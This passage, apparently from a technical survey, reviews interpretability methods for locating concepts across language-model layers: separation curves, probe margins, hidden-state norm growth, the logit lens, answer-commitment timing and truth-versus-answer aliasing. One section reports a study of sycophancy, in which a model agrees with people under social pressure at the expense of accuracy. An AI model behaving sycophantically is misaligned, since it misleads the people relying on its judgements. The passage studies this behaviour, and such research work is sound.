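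The method gave a very different result in the other model tested, Llama-3.2-1B, where the belief point for truthfulness was layer 1 of 16. Models might differ this much, but the average truthfulness score at the belief point was only 0.11 in Llama, compared with 41.87 in Gemma. The two models' scales aren't comparable, but even a flat, noisy curve has a steepest step, so the method will pick out a layer even when little changes there.

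Another weakness is that the definition uses only the positive examples. If the scores of true and false statements both rise by 10 between two layers, the average for true statements jumps, but the probe separates the two groups no better than before. The score also grows when the norm of the hidden state grows, a problem for any measure based on raw margins.

### Concept allocation zones

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, argues that a concept forms over a stretch of layers, so that looking for a single best layer is a mistake. The method starts from a measure of separation at each layer *l*:

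S(l) = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋))

The numerator of S(l) is the distance between the average hidden states of positive and negative examples. The denominator measures how widely examples of the same class scatter, where tr Σ adds up their variance over all directions. Henry plots S(l) against depth and divides the curve into concept allocation zones at the low points between neighbouring peaks. Two further metrics describe how coherent the separating direction is and how quickly separation changes from layer to layer.

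Across 35 models and seven concepts, the curve often had more than one peak. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry found an average of 2.21 zones per concept across 29 models and 17 concepts. Only 113 of the 493 model-concept pairs had a single zone. If these peaks are real, there is often no single layer at which a concept forms.

But S(l) can also peak and dip for reasons that don't affect a probe. Suppose the class averages are 2 apart and the scatter is 4, so S = 0.5. If the next layer adds enough variation in unrelated directions to double the scatter to 8, S falls to 0.25, but a trained probe can ignore those directions and classify as well as before. A dip in S followed by a second peak therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has removed the concept and rebuilt it.

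The method assigns every layer to a zone, so finding a zone isn't evidence of anything by itself. Henry sets no threshold for membership but scores each zone to distinguish weak ones from strong ones. The boundaries also depend on the rules and the data. The deepest zone always ends at the last layer, whatever the curve looks like there, and most boundaries moved closer to the output when Henry increased the number of pairs to 250 per concept.

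The depth assigned to a concept can also change with the method used to measure it. When Henry ranked 17 concepts by the depth of their highest peak, exfiltration (smuggling data out) was the deepest. When the ranking instead used the layer just after the end of the highest-scoring zone, exfiltration fell to sixth deepest and certainty moved from the middle of the ranking to second deepest. Henry had also predicted that interventions would work best in the middle of a zone, but reports that the results don't support this.

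### How far the direction turns

A concept's direction can change while probe accuracy stays the same. *Geometric Evolution Maps* measures this change by computing the direction separately at every layer, as a difference in means, and taking the cosine between the directions at the first and last layers of a zone. A cosine of 0 means the two directions are perpendicular.

The cosine averaged 0.285 over the 493 combinations and was below 0.5 in 91.5% of them. Estimation error can't easily explain this, since directions estimated from two halves of the same set of pairs usually had a cosine of about 0.97. But Henry measured that agreement only at the layer with the highest separation, and acknowledges that directions at the start of a zone are noisier. Zones that span more layers also tend to have lower cosines (a correlation of −0.53), so the average depends partly on how finely the method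 divides the network.

It is less clear what the turning means, because a growing answer component could cause it without any change in the concept component. In the two-component model from the previous section, the difference in means is proportional to αu + ρβv, where u is the concept direction and v the answer direction. Suppose ρ = 1, α = 1 at both layers, and β rises from 0 at an early layer to 3 at a late one. The direction then goes from u to u + 3v, and the cosine between these is 1/√10, or about 0.32, which is close to Henry's average.

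A low cosine could therefore mean that the model encodes the concept in a new way, or that a component correlated with the concept has grown. Henry's models only read passages, so their growing component would be a prediction of the coming text rather than an answer to a question. A frozen probe, trained at the early layer and applied unchanged to the later one, can help distinguish the two explanations. In the example, a probe along u would work equally well at both layers, but it would fail at the later layer if the concept had moved to a perpendicular direction.

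Even at the same layer, two accurate probes can find different directions. In Nabi's experiment, the difference in means and the logistic regression weights had a cosine of about 0.73 near layer 15, although each separated the two groups almost perfectly. Another limitation is that Henry ignores the sign of the cosine, so a reversed direction counts as unchanged. This would hide a layer where true and false statements swap sides.

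Henry calls the first layer after a zone the "handoff layer" and describes it as the point where the direction has settled. But the rule for finding this layer just adds one to the zone's last layer, or uses the network's last layer if the zone ends there, without considering rotation. An earlier version of the paper described a threshold on the speed of rotation, but Henry now says the software never used it.

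Of the 1,091 zones, 493 end at the last layer, so the comparison across the boundary uses the same direction twice and gives a cosine of exactly 1. For the other 598, the cosine between the directions at the zone's last layer and the next layer averaged 0.828. Henry did not measure whether the direction changes further before the output.

The most direct test compared removing the concept's direction at the handoff layers with removing it at the layers of peak separation. Removal at the handoff layers left less separation at the output in 341 of 493 cases (69%). But handoff layers are always at least as deep as the peaks, which leaves the model fewer layers in which to restore the distinction. When Henry compared them with other layers at matched depth, removal at the handoff layers left less separation only 53% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The results support removing the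 direction late, but not specifically at the handoff layer.

### When the answer token becomes readable

Unlike the methods so far, which follow a concept label, the logit lens follows the model's output. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding directly to the hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary and requires no trained probe.

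Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses it in the Linear Accessibility Profile, which includes two measures of how readable the correct answer is at each layer. The first is logit-lens accuracy, the share of prompts for which the correct token gets the highest score among roughly 256,000. The second uses a trained decoder, a small nonlinear network with about 2.4 million weights. It adds a correction to the hidden state before the same normalisation and unembedding, and it learns this correction from 80% of the prompts. (The profile also measures how sensitive the output is to small random changes at each layer.)

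On Gemma-2-2B, whose layers Billa numbers from 0 to 25, logit-lens accuracy was zero through layer 15 in all five groups of prompts, and it emerged between layers 18 and 24. For three of the groups, the trained decoder succeeded much earlier:

| Prompt | Answer | Decoder first above 50% | Logit lens first above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," | "Thursday" | layer 1 | layer 19 |
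| "Paris is the capital of" | "France" | layer 7 | layer 22 |
| "2 + 5 =" | "7" | layer 11 | layer 21 |
| "The opposite of hot is" | "cold" | layer 19 | layer 18 |
| "hot is to cold as big is to" | "small" | layer 20 | layer 17 |

In the last two groups, the decoder reached its threshold slightly later, which may be because that threshold was higher. These figures contradict Billa's statement elsewhere in the paper that the decoder was above 70% at layer 15 for all five groups.

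Both measures target the answer token, so they cannot show whether a concept appears at a different layer from the answer. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the fact and the correct continuation are both "France". The logit lens also tracks the answer the model actually gives. At its best layer, the lens identified the correct token for 47% to 95% of the prompts that the model answered correctly, depending on the group, but for at most 17% of the prompts that the model did not answer correctly.

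The decoder may also succeed at early layers because it computes part of the answer itself. At layer 1, the hidden states may contain little more than the fact that the last day in the list was Wednesday. A decoder with millions of weights can easily learn to turn "Wednesday" into "Thursday", especially since days, months and letters of the alphabet offer few distinct answers. Its accuracy would then show that the hidden states contain the information needed to compute the answer, but not that the model has computed it.

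Billa interprets the gap between the two measures as evidence that the model first encodes the answer nonlinearly. This is doubtful because, in the same paper, a trained linear probe (logistic regression) classified the prompts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer from 0 to 25. Classifying the prompts is easier than picking one token out of 256,000, but the result shows that relevant information was linearly readable from the start. The logit lens missed it because its weights are fixed to the directions the model uses at the output.

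Billa also tried the tuned lens, which adds a trained linear correction at each layer. With it, the answers appeared 2 to 5 layers earlier, and accuracy on geography at layer 22 rose from 26% to 70%. The ordinary logit lens therefore detects the answer too late, although the correction didn't close the whole gap.

The answer may also emerge more gradually than it seems to. On arithmetic, logit-lens accuracy was 0.4% at layer 20, 26% at layer 21 and 55% at layer 22. But accuracy counts only the top-ranked token, so the correct token could climb from 100,000th place to second over ten layers without changing the score, and then move up one more place and be counted as a success.

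In Gemma, the logit lens's accuracy on arithmetic peaked at 69% at layer 23 and fell to 57% at layer 25, the last layer. This fall is suspicious, because applying the logit lens to the last layer's output should reproduce the model's own answers, which were 66% correct. The tuned lens removed a similar drop in Qwen and Pythia, so Billa attributes the drop in those models to mismatched normalisation and suggests that Gemma's last layer is organised differently. But the final normalisation is made for the last layer, so there should be no mismatch. Some software libraries return the last hidden state already normalised, so Billa may have normalised it twice.

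As in Gemma, logit-lens accuracy in three other models with 7 to 8 billion parameters stayed at zero for the first 70% to 80% of the layers and rose in the last quarter.

### Three stages in a study of sycophancy

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) tracked separation, the effect of interventions, and the output in the same model. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy, and distinguished three modes, in which the model agrees out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict.

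A language model wrote 948 situations with social pressure to agree, such as a manager asking for approval of misleading results. Gemma-2-9B-it, which has 42 layers, responded to each situation under four system prompts. Three each described a person with one of the modes, and the fourth described a balanced, honest person. Jain and colleagues recorded the hidden state at layers 14, 18, 22, 26, 30 and 34, at the last position of each of the 3,792 resulting prompts.

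Linear probes told the modes apart with 100% accuracy on held-out situations from layer 14 onwards. Layer 14 was the earliest layer recorded, so the results don't show where the modes first became separable. The clusters were tightest and furthest apart at layer 18, though the true peak in separation could lie anywhere between layers 14 and 22.

To find out when the model uses the distinction, Jain and colleagues removed the main directions of each mode at one layer and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They subtracted the effect of removing random directions, then divided by the effect of deleting the layer's whole output, from which they had also subtracted the random effect. The result is 0 if removing the main directions has no more effect than removing random ones, and 1 if it has as much effect as deleting the whole output.

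This measure peaked at layer 22 for the warm mode and at layer 26 for the conflict-avoiding mode, about 80 times higher than at layer 18. But the highest value was only 0.063, so the removed directions carried a small part of the effect, and the rest may peak at different layers. Later interventions have an advantage because fewer layers remain to compensate for them, but this can't fully explain the pattern because the measure was below its peak by layers 30 and 34.

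For the third stage, Jain and colleagues used the logit lens to compare each mode's token probabilities with those under the honest system prompt. The modes had nearly identical probabilities until about layer 23. Output commitment, meaning divergence from the honest condition's probabilities, peaked around layers 32 to 33. This divergence doesn't show that the model has settled on a particular answer, and it concerns only the first token of a reply that may run to several sentences.

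The order of the three stages suggests that the model first represents a mode, then acts on it and finally expresses it, but the probes could reach 100% just by recognising the description of a person that every prompt for a given mode shares. Jain and colleagues therefore also trained probes on situations meant to induce each mode without such a description, and these probes reached 96.7% at layer 18. This result rules out the system prompt as the only explanation, but the situations for different modes may differ in wording, and the paper mentions regularities in the text as a possible cause.

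At layer 18, the probes detect a difference that the logit lens doesn't yet show in the output probabilities. This is some evidence that the probes aren't reading the output token, but it's weak because Billa's results show that the logit lens can miss information about an answer for many layers. The difference also doesn't show whether the probes read a mode of sycophancy or the text meant to produce it.

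## Why do probe margins grow near the output?

Once a probe separates its two classes perfectly, its accuracy and AUROC can't rise further, but the gap between the two classes' scores can keep growing. This gap is often widest in the last layers. *CLUE* (2025), for example, measures the distance between the average activation vectors of successful and failed attempts at a task. The two groups overlap in the early layers and form compact, distinct clusters in the final ones.

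The gap may widen with depth because the model represents the concept more clearly, because hidden states get longer, or because the model's answer is taking shape. Whether researchers can distinguish these explanations depends partly on how they measure the gap.

### Five quantities called "margin"

The raw margin is the difference between the average scores of the two classes, w · (μ₊ − μ₋), usually with w rescaled to length 1. It has the same units as the hidden state. If w is the difference in means, the raw margin is the distance between the two class averages, which is what *CLUE* plots.

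The relative margin divides the raw margin by the average length, or norm, of the hidden states at that layer. The standardised margin divides it by the within-class spread, meaning the standard deviation of the scores among examples of the same class. Only the standardised margin determines how much the classes overlap. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

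AUROC = Φ(standardised margin / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A standardised margin of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.92.

Suppose that at an early layer, true statements average +1 and false ones −1, with a spread of 1 and a hidden-state norm of 10. The table shows how three possible changes at a later layer would affect these measures.

| | Raw margin | Relative margin | Standardised margin | AUROC |
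|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.92 |
| The whole hidden state triples in size | 6 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.92 |
| An unrelated component grows until the norm is 30 | 2 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Only the class averages move apart | 6 | 0.58 | 6 | above 0.999 |

Tripling the size of the whole hidden state also triples the raw margin, but the probe separates the classes no better. When an unrelated component grows, the relative margin falls by two-thirds, although the probe works just as well. Henry warns that raw distances are misleading when the spread differs between layers, which is why the separation measure S(l) divides by the spread.

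Many papers instead report the score of a logistic regression. This score is a log-odds, and its size depends on how researchers fit the probe. If the classes overlap and there is no penalty on large weights, tripling the hidden states makes the fitted weights a third as large and leaves the scores unchanged. In that case, for normally distributed classes, the gap between the average scores is the square of the standardised margin, so when the margin rises from 2 to 4, the gap rises from 4 to 16.

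If a probe separates the training examples perfectly, scaling up its weights always reduces the loss. An example with a score of 1 on the correct side contributes 0.31 to the loss. Doubling all the weights reduces this to 0.13, and multiplying them by ten reduces it to 0.00005. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the length of w then grows without limit, while its direction settles on the boundary that keeps the closest examples as far away as possible. The margin therefore depends on when training stops or on how strong the penalty on large weights is. Probes often have more weights than training examples, so perfect separation is common.

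Penalizing large probe weights doesn't make layers comparable either. If one layer's hidden states are three times as long as another's, weights a third as large produce the same scores, and a penalty on squared weights is only a ninth as large. The same penalty therefore allows higher scores at the layer with longer hidden states. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reduces this problem by rescaling every entry of the hidden state to the same variance at each layer. This rescaling doesn't change whether a weighted sum can separate the classes.

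The last of the five is the logit difference, logit(True) − logit(False), which needs no trained probe. At earlier layers, researchers can estimate it with the logit lens. The model normalises the hidden state before computing its logits, so a longer hidden state doesn't by itself increase the logit difference.

### Hidden states get longer with depth

*Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) measured the norm of the hidden state after each layer in a range of language models. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to nearly a factor of five. If the difference between classes grew in proportion to the norm, the raw margin would grow by the same factor.

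Heimersheim and Turner guess that the growth comes from normalisation. Each block receives a rescaled copy of the hidden state, so it is hard for a layer to erase an earlier vector *v* by adding exactly −*v*. It is easier to write new information at a slightly larger size, so that older information makes up a smaller share of the total. They have better evidence that the growth is built into the weights. When they fed random inputs of a standard size into the feed-forward blocks of layers 30 to 43, the outputs grew with depth at the same rate as in normal use.

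*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) adds that a hidden state's norm has little effect on the next block's output, which depends far more on the state's direction. Training therefore does little to keep the norm constant.

Norm growth varies between models, and Heimersheim and Turner found decreases in some. If the raw margin tripled in a model whose norms only doubled, norm growth could explain only part of the increase. *LayerRoPE* (2026) states that norms often grow by several orders of magnitude. It measures growth from the input embeddings, before the first layer, which may explain part of the difference from the factor of five in GPT2-XL.

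A larger norm doesn't automatically increase a probe's margin. The residual stream is a sum, so when later layers add unrelated vectors, a concept component written by an early layer stays the same size but becomes a smaller part of the whole. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes the same effect for updates, where a vector of fixed size can turn a short hidden state substantially but a long one only slightly. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a hidden state of length 2 by 27 degrees, but one of length 20 by only 3 degrees. If the raw margin grows, later layers must have written something that differs between the classes. They may have amplified the old concept component, which Heimersheim and Turner consider plausible for information the model needs much later, or added something that correlates with it.

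### How much of the growth is scale?

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested the role of scale in OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer model with public training checkpoints. The probes distinguished morally loaded sentences from neutral ones in 240 pairs, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". After the first few thousand training steps, their accuracy averaged about 95% over all layers and hardly changed.

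To find differences that accuracy didn't show, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the hidden states until a probe's accuracy fell below 60%. A probe with a larger raw margin can withstand more noise. At the last of the 37 checkpoints, probes on late layers withstood about 7 times as much noise as probes on early layers, and at an earlier checkpoint nearly 15 times as much. The moral distinction seemed to become much more robust with depth.

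But the typical size of a hidden-state entry also grew about eightfold, from 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones, so the same amount of noise was proportionally much larger in an early layer. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same size and retrained the probes, late layers tolerated only about twice as much noise as early ones. At 8 of the 37 checkpoints, tolerance no longer increased steadily from early to late layers. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim that the remaining twofold difference is real, because the same noise can affect layers differently if their hidden states vary mostly along a few directions.

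Scale can also distort comparisons between two models at the same layer. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned one copy of the model on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" and another on fables and fairy tales. The average noise tolerance was 2.90 for the first copy and 4.11 for the second, or 1.37 and 1.75 after rescaling. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that rescaling removed about two-thirds of the difference between the copies. But rescaling roughly halves both copies' values, so the differences before and after are in different units. In relative terms, the first copy's tolerance was 29% lower than the second's before rescaling and 22% lower afterwards, so scale accounts for only about a quarter of the difference.

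Dividing by the norm can even create a separation. Dividing all the hidden states at a layer by the same number leaves the AUROC unchanged, but dividing each one by its own norm can change it. Suppose one entry equals 1 in every hidden state, and the norm is 2 for true statements and 4 for false ones. After division, this entry is 0.5 for true statements and 0.25 for false ones, so a probe can separate them perfectly using an entry that contained no information before. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a small theoretical model, a linear probe can separate true from false samples after normalisation but not before. The model can use this separation because its next block receives the normalised state. But a researcher who normalises each hidden state may be measuring something that a probe on the raw hidden state could not read.

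### A clearer concept or an approaching answer

If scale explains the growing margin, the class averages and the spread grow together, so the standardised margin and the AUROC stay flat. If later layers represent the concept more clearly, the standardised margin rises, and true statements score higher than false ones whatever the model is about to answer. If later layers prepare the answer, the standardised margin also rises as long as the answer agrees with the concept, but a true statement gets a low score when the model is about to call it false. All three can happen in the same model.

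Henry writes that in the last layers the hidden state turns from an abstract representation into a prediction of the next word, and that the separation of a concept can decline there. If so, a standardised margin that keeps growing up to the output would fit better with the model preparing its answer than with the concept becoming clearer. Henry offers this as a general description of late layers, though, and not as a rule for every concept.

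There is more direct evidence that the answer itself becomes more pronounced with depth. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to three models that answer questions about images. At each layer, they measured the correct answer's lead, which is its logit minus the highest logit of any other token. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, the correct answer had no clear lead in roughly the first half. The lead emerged from about layer 21 and peaked at +9.2 at layer 31. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, it peaked at +8.4 at layer 27.

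In the 18-layer PaliGemma-3B, the lead peaked at +10.9 at layer 14 and then partly declined, so even the answer's margin doesn't always keep growing until the output. The decline also contradicts the title of Mann and colleagues' plot of these curves, which describes the growth as monotonic.

Mann and colleagues call this quantity a "truth margin", but it compares output tokens, and computing it requires knowing the correct answer. They report an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.72 when using it to predict whether the model answers correctly. This is surprisingly low, because at the last layer the margin is positive exactly when the correct token has the highest logit, so on yes/no questions it should predict correctness almost perfectly. The low values may therefore come from earlier layers or from questions with longer answers.

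### The last layer always contains the answer

In most current models, a linear probe at the last layer can always read which of two one-word answers the model prefers. The final normalisation in these models, RMSNorm, divides the hidden state by its root mean square, RMS(h), and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Billa notes that all the transformers in that study use it. If γ is the list of learned weights and U_True and U_False are the unembedding weights of the two answer tokens, then

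logit(True) − logit(False) = (w_out · h) / RMS(h), with w_out = γ ⊙ (U_True − U_False)

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. RMS(h) is always positive, so dividing by it can't change the sign. The model prefers "True" exactly when w_out · h is positive. This is a linear probe with no constant term, and it matches the model's preference on every example.

For example, suppose the hidden state has two entries, γ is (1, 2), and the difference between the unembedding weights is (1, −1), so that w_out = (1, −2). For the hidden state (3, 1), w_out · h is 3 − 2 = 1. Dividing by the hidden state's root mean square, about 2.24, gives a logit difference of 0.45. Doubling the hidden state to (6, 2) doubles both w_out · h and the root mean square, so the logit difference stays at 0.45. The probe's raw margin therefore doubles while the model's probabilities stay the same.

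The argument applies to the position just before the answer, when each answer is a single token and the model picks the more likely one. Older models such as GPT-2 use a normalisation that also adds a learned constant to each entry, so a linear probe may only approximate the model's choice.

The direction w_out is the same for every prompt, because it depends only on the model's weights and the two answer tokens. A "truth" probe that found this direction would work on any topic for which the model answers correctly, so a test on new topics, like the one by Long and colleagues, can't rule out that the probe uses it. A trained probe doesn't have to use w_out, and researchers can remove it to see what remains. But if the truth and the model's answer always agree in the training data, training doesn't penalize the probe for using it.

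### Two components at successive layers

The two-component model from the section on building probes shows what happens to a "truth" probe when only the answer grows. As before, the hidden state is αc·u + βa·v plus noise, where c is the concept label and a is the coming answer. Suppose the two always agree in training (ρ = 1). The concept component has strength α = 1 at every layer, while the strength of the answer component, β, rises from 0.2 to 3. A new difference-in-means probe at each layer, rescaled to length 1, has the direction

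w = (αu + βv) / √(α² + β²)

The probe's margin on the training examples is 2√(α² + β²). In disagreement cases, the model's answer is the opposite of the concept label. For example, a true statement that the model is about to call "False" has c = +1 and a = −1, so its average score is (α² − β²) / √(α² + β²). The table also shows AUROCs for noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

| β | Margin in training | AUROC in training | Score of a true statement the model will call "False" | AUROC on disagreement cases |
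|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.04 | 0.93 | +0.94 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 0.94 | +0.67 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4.47 | above 0.999 | −1.34 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 6.32 | above 0.999 | −2.53 | below 0.001 |

The margin triples and the training AUROC approaches 1, although the concept component never changes. On disagreement cases, the probe gets worse at every step. Its score reaches zero when the two components are equally strong and changes sign once the answer component is stronger. A researcher who picks the layer with the best training results would pick the probe that follows the answer most closely.

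A frozen probe would do better here. If the researcher trains the probe at β = 0.2 and applies it unchanged at the layer where β = 3, its margin still grows from 2.04 to 3.14, but a true statement that the model is about to call "False" keeps a positive score of 0.39. Most of the problem comes from fitting a new probe at each layer, which gives the growing answer component more weight each time.

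Other changes can produce exactly the same raw margin of 6.32:

| What grows between the early and the late layer | Raw margin | Standardised margin | Score of a true statement the model will call "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (early layer) | 2.04 | 2.04 | +0.94 |
| The whole hidden state, including noise, by a factor of 3.1 | 6.32 | 2.04 | +2.92 |
| Only the concept component, from 1 to 3.16 | 6.32 | 6.32 | +3.14 |
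| Only the answer component, from 0.2 to 3 | 6.32 | 6.32 | −2.53 |

Dividing the margin by the spread of the scores identifies the case where everything grew. But the last two rows, a clearer concept and a stronger answer, have identical score distributions on the training examples, so no margin computed from those scores can tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires examples where the model's answer doesn't match the concept.

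### Measuring commitment without a probe

To tell whether a probe reads the model's eventual answer, researchers need to know when that answer becomes fixed. The model's probabilities measure this more directly than a second probe trained to predict the answer, which would raise the same questions as the first.

Just before a one-word answer, the logit difference is enough. It is less useful while the model is still writing out its reasoning, because the next token will then be part of the reasoning, not "yes" or "no". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, solve this by computing the probability of a complete final line for each answer. At any point in the reply, they calculate

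δ = log P("Verdict: yes") − log P("Verdict: no")

Here P is the probability that the model continues with exactly this text, which is the product of its probabilities for each token. If several phrasings count as the same answer, we add their probabilities.

Suppose halfway through its reasoning, the model gives "Verdict: yes" a probability of 0.004% and "Verdict: no" a probability of 0.0005%. Both probabilities are tiny because the model would normally write the rest of its reasoning first. But their ratio is 8 to 1, so δ is log 8, or about 2.1, and "yes" has 89% of the two answers' combined probability.

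Letting the model finish its reply from that point wouldn't work in this experiment. The model always picked the most likely token, so it would reproduce the rest of the same reply from any point and appear committed from the first token.

A large δ means the model favours one answer over the other if it has to give a verdict at that point. It doesn't measure a belief independent of wording. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues scored only the answer words instead of complete final lines, both methods scored the same answer higher in 89% to 100% of cases, depending on the prompt.

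### When Qwen3-4B settles on an answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues used this measure on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 36-layer model. In the basic task, the model decides whether the sum of four numbers is even. It must write five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". Two variants reword the prompt or replace the answer words with "affirmative" and "negative". In another task, the model decides whether the sum of the first two numbers is larger than the sum of the other two.

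The answer onset is the first token at which a simple program can read the verdict from the final line. The commitment time is the earliest point before the onset where δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and never later switches to the other answer. A δ of 2 means that the favoured answer has 88% of the probability shared between the two answers. The lead is the number of tokens between commitment and onset.

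| Task | Mean answer onset (token) | Mean lead (tokens) | Mean lead in a stricter replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Same task, reworded prompt | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Same task, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Which sum is larger? | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The model's answer was therefore settled, on average, 17 to 31 tokens before the program could read it. The replication, which used stricter controls on reply format, found much shorter but still positive leads. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also found positive leads in three other models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B.

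The even-or-odd tasks are weaker evidence than the mean leads suggest. A few long leads pull up the mean, while the median is only 9 or 10 tokens. More importantly, the program checks only the final line, but the model has already written "even" or "odd" in the line before it, where a person could read the answer. That word comes only a few tokens before the verdict, so leads of 3 to 5 tokens may begin when the model writes it. The commitment would then come before the formal verdict but not before the answer appears in the text.

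The comparison of two sums is more convincing. The average onset was at token 37, with a lead of 31 tokens, so the model typically committed after about five tokens, when it had hardly begun to write its calculation. It may have estimated from the four numbers alone which side was larger.

This task also shows that the model can commit to a wrong answer. It answered 54 of the 64 questions correctly. In 8 of the 10 wrong replies, it committed to the wrong answer, on average 18.6 tokens before the verdict. Its final preference for the chosen answer was weaker in those eight replies (average δ of 6.2) than when it committed to the correct answer (13.8). A probe that read how strongly the model prefers its answer could therefore predict errors to some extent without any separate record of the truth. However, this difference is uncertain because it is based on only eight wrong replies.

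Researchers can determine the commitment time only after the reply is complete, because an early preference may still change. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried a simple rule that marks commitment as soon as δ is at least 2 in either direction and has favoured the same answer for three tokens. In the even-or-odd tasks, the rule fired almost immediately and predicted the final answer only 51% to 52% of the time, no better than chance.

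### The coming answer is readable halfway through the network

Zhang, Chen and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict δ from the hidden state before the verdict, using ridge regression, which predicts a number instead of a class and penalises large weights. At layer 21 of 36, its predictions correlated with the true δ at 0.93 to 0.955 on unseen replies, as long as the prompt had the same form as in training. Layers 20 to 23 worked best. A linear probe can therefore read the coming answer well before the last layers, where Billa's logit lens first detected answers in other models.

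The hidden state also contains information about how far the reply has progressed, and δ tends to grow as the verdict approaches. To separate preference from progress, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a network to compress the hidden state into one set of numbers for each. For the basic task, the preference numbers predicted δ with a correlation of 0.94, and the progress numbers with a correlation of 0.72. The model's preference is more than a by-product of progress, but this method didn't separate them cleanly.

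The probe transferred poorly to different prompts. When it was trained on two forms of the even-or-odd task and tested on the third, the correlation was 0.77 for the basic prompt and 0.73 for the prompt with different answer words, but only 0.44 for the reworded prompt. A version that combined several layers reached 0.38 on the reworded prompt. When the training data included all three forms, a single probe worked well on each of them. The information was therefore present in every form, but training on some prompts didn't produce the direction that worked for another. Shifting and rescaling the hidden states didn't fix the poor transfer.

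Poor transfer is therefore no evidence that a "truth" probe reads something other than the answer, because a probe for the answer can also transfer poorly. A direction that a probe can read may also have little influence on the answer. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues pushed the hidden state at layer 24 along a direction that predicts δ, the strongest push moved δ by only 0.12 on average, while the typical distance to the other answer was about 2.6.

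These results also suggest that a probe can read the model's eventual answer before that answer appears, which weakens a common defence of concept probes. At layer 21 of Qwen3-4B, a weighted sum of the hidden state could recover the model's preference while the model was still writing its calculation, even when its eventual answer was wrong. A "truth" probe trained on the same hidden states, using examples the model answers correctly, could score well by reading that preference many tokens before the answer.

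## Can a probe tell a concept from an answer when the two always agree in training?

Fitting a probe uses only hidden states and their labels, not the name of the concept the labels stand for. Suppose a model answers all 1,000 True/False questions in a training set correctly. The labels for "the statement is true" and "the model will answer 'True'" are then identical, so fitting a probe to either set gives the same weights.

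Jayabahu calls this complete agreement perfect aliasing. Only cases where truth and answer differ can show which of the two labels the probe follows. As long as the model keeps answering correctly, more examples of the same kind won't show this, and neither will a held-out test on new topics. The fitted probe's weights already determine its output when the two labels differ. The argument doesn't imply that the probe reads a mixture of truth and answer, or that the hidden state contains a separate direction for each.

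Probes for correctness have the same problem as probes for truth, because the model usually judges correct answers to be correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) reports that when the model confidently misjudges an answer, probes trained on correctness often follow the model's judgement.

### Statements with and without "not"

An earlier case of aliasing involves no answer at all. Several researchers had found that truth probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", failed on negated ones, such as "The city of Tokyo is not in Japan". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this failure by approximating the hidden state as

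h = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

Here μ is the average hidden state for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

If all the training statements are affirmative, p is always +1, so τ and τp are the same label. The difference in means is then 2(t_G + t_P). A probe along this direction gives a negated statement the score 2τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²), plus a constant for the topic. If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones on the same topic.

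The label τp is +1 for both "Tokyo is in Japan" and "Tokyo is not in Japan", and −1 for both "Tokyo is in Peru" and "Tokyo is not in Peru". It therefore records whether the city and country match, regardless of the word "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish this match from truth.

Bürger and colleagues tested both directions at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B on topics excluded from training. Both separated true from false affirmative statements with AUROCs close to 1. On negated statements, the AUROC for t_G stayed close to 1, while the AUROC for t_P fell close to 0. Ordinary logistic regression did about as well as t_G once the training data included both kinds of statement, so the improvement came from the data rather than a special method.

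In later work, the failure depended on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes trained on simple affirmative facts scored almost perfectly on such facts from layer 4 onward. On negated facts, their AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they worked well only in the middle layers. One plausible explanation is that the early layers represent whether the city and country match but haven't yet combined this with the "not".

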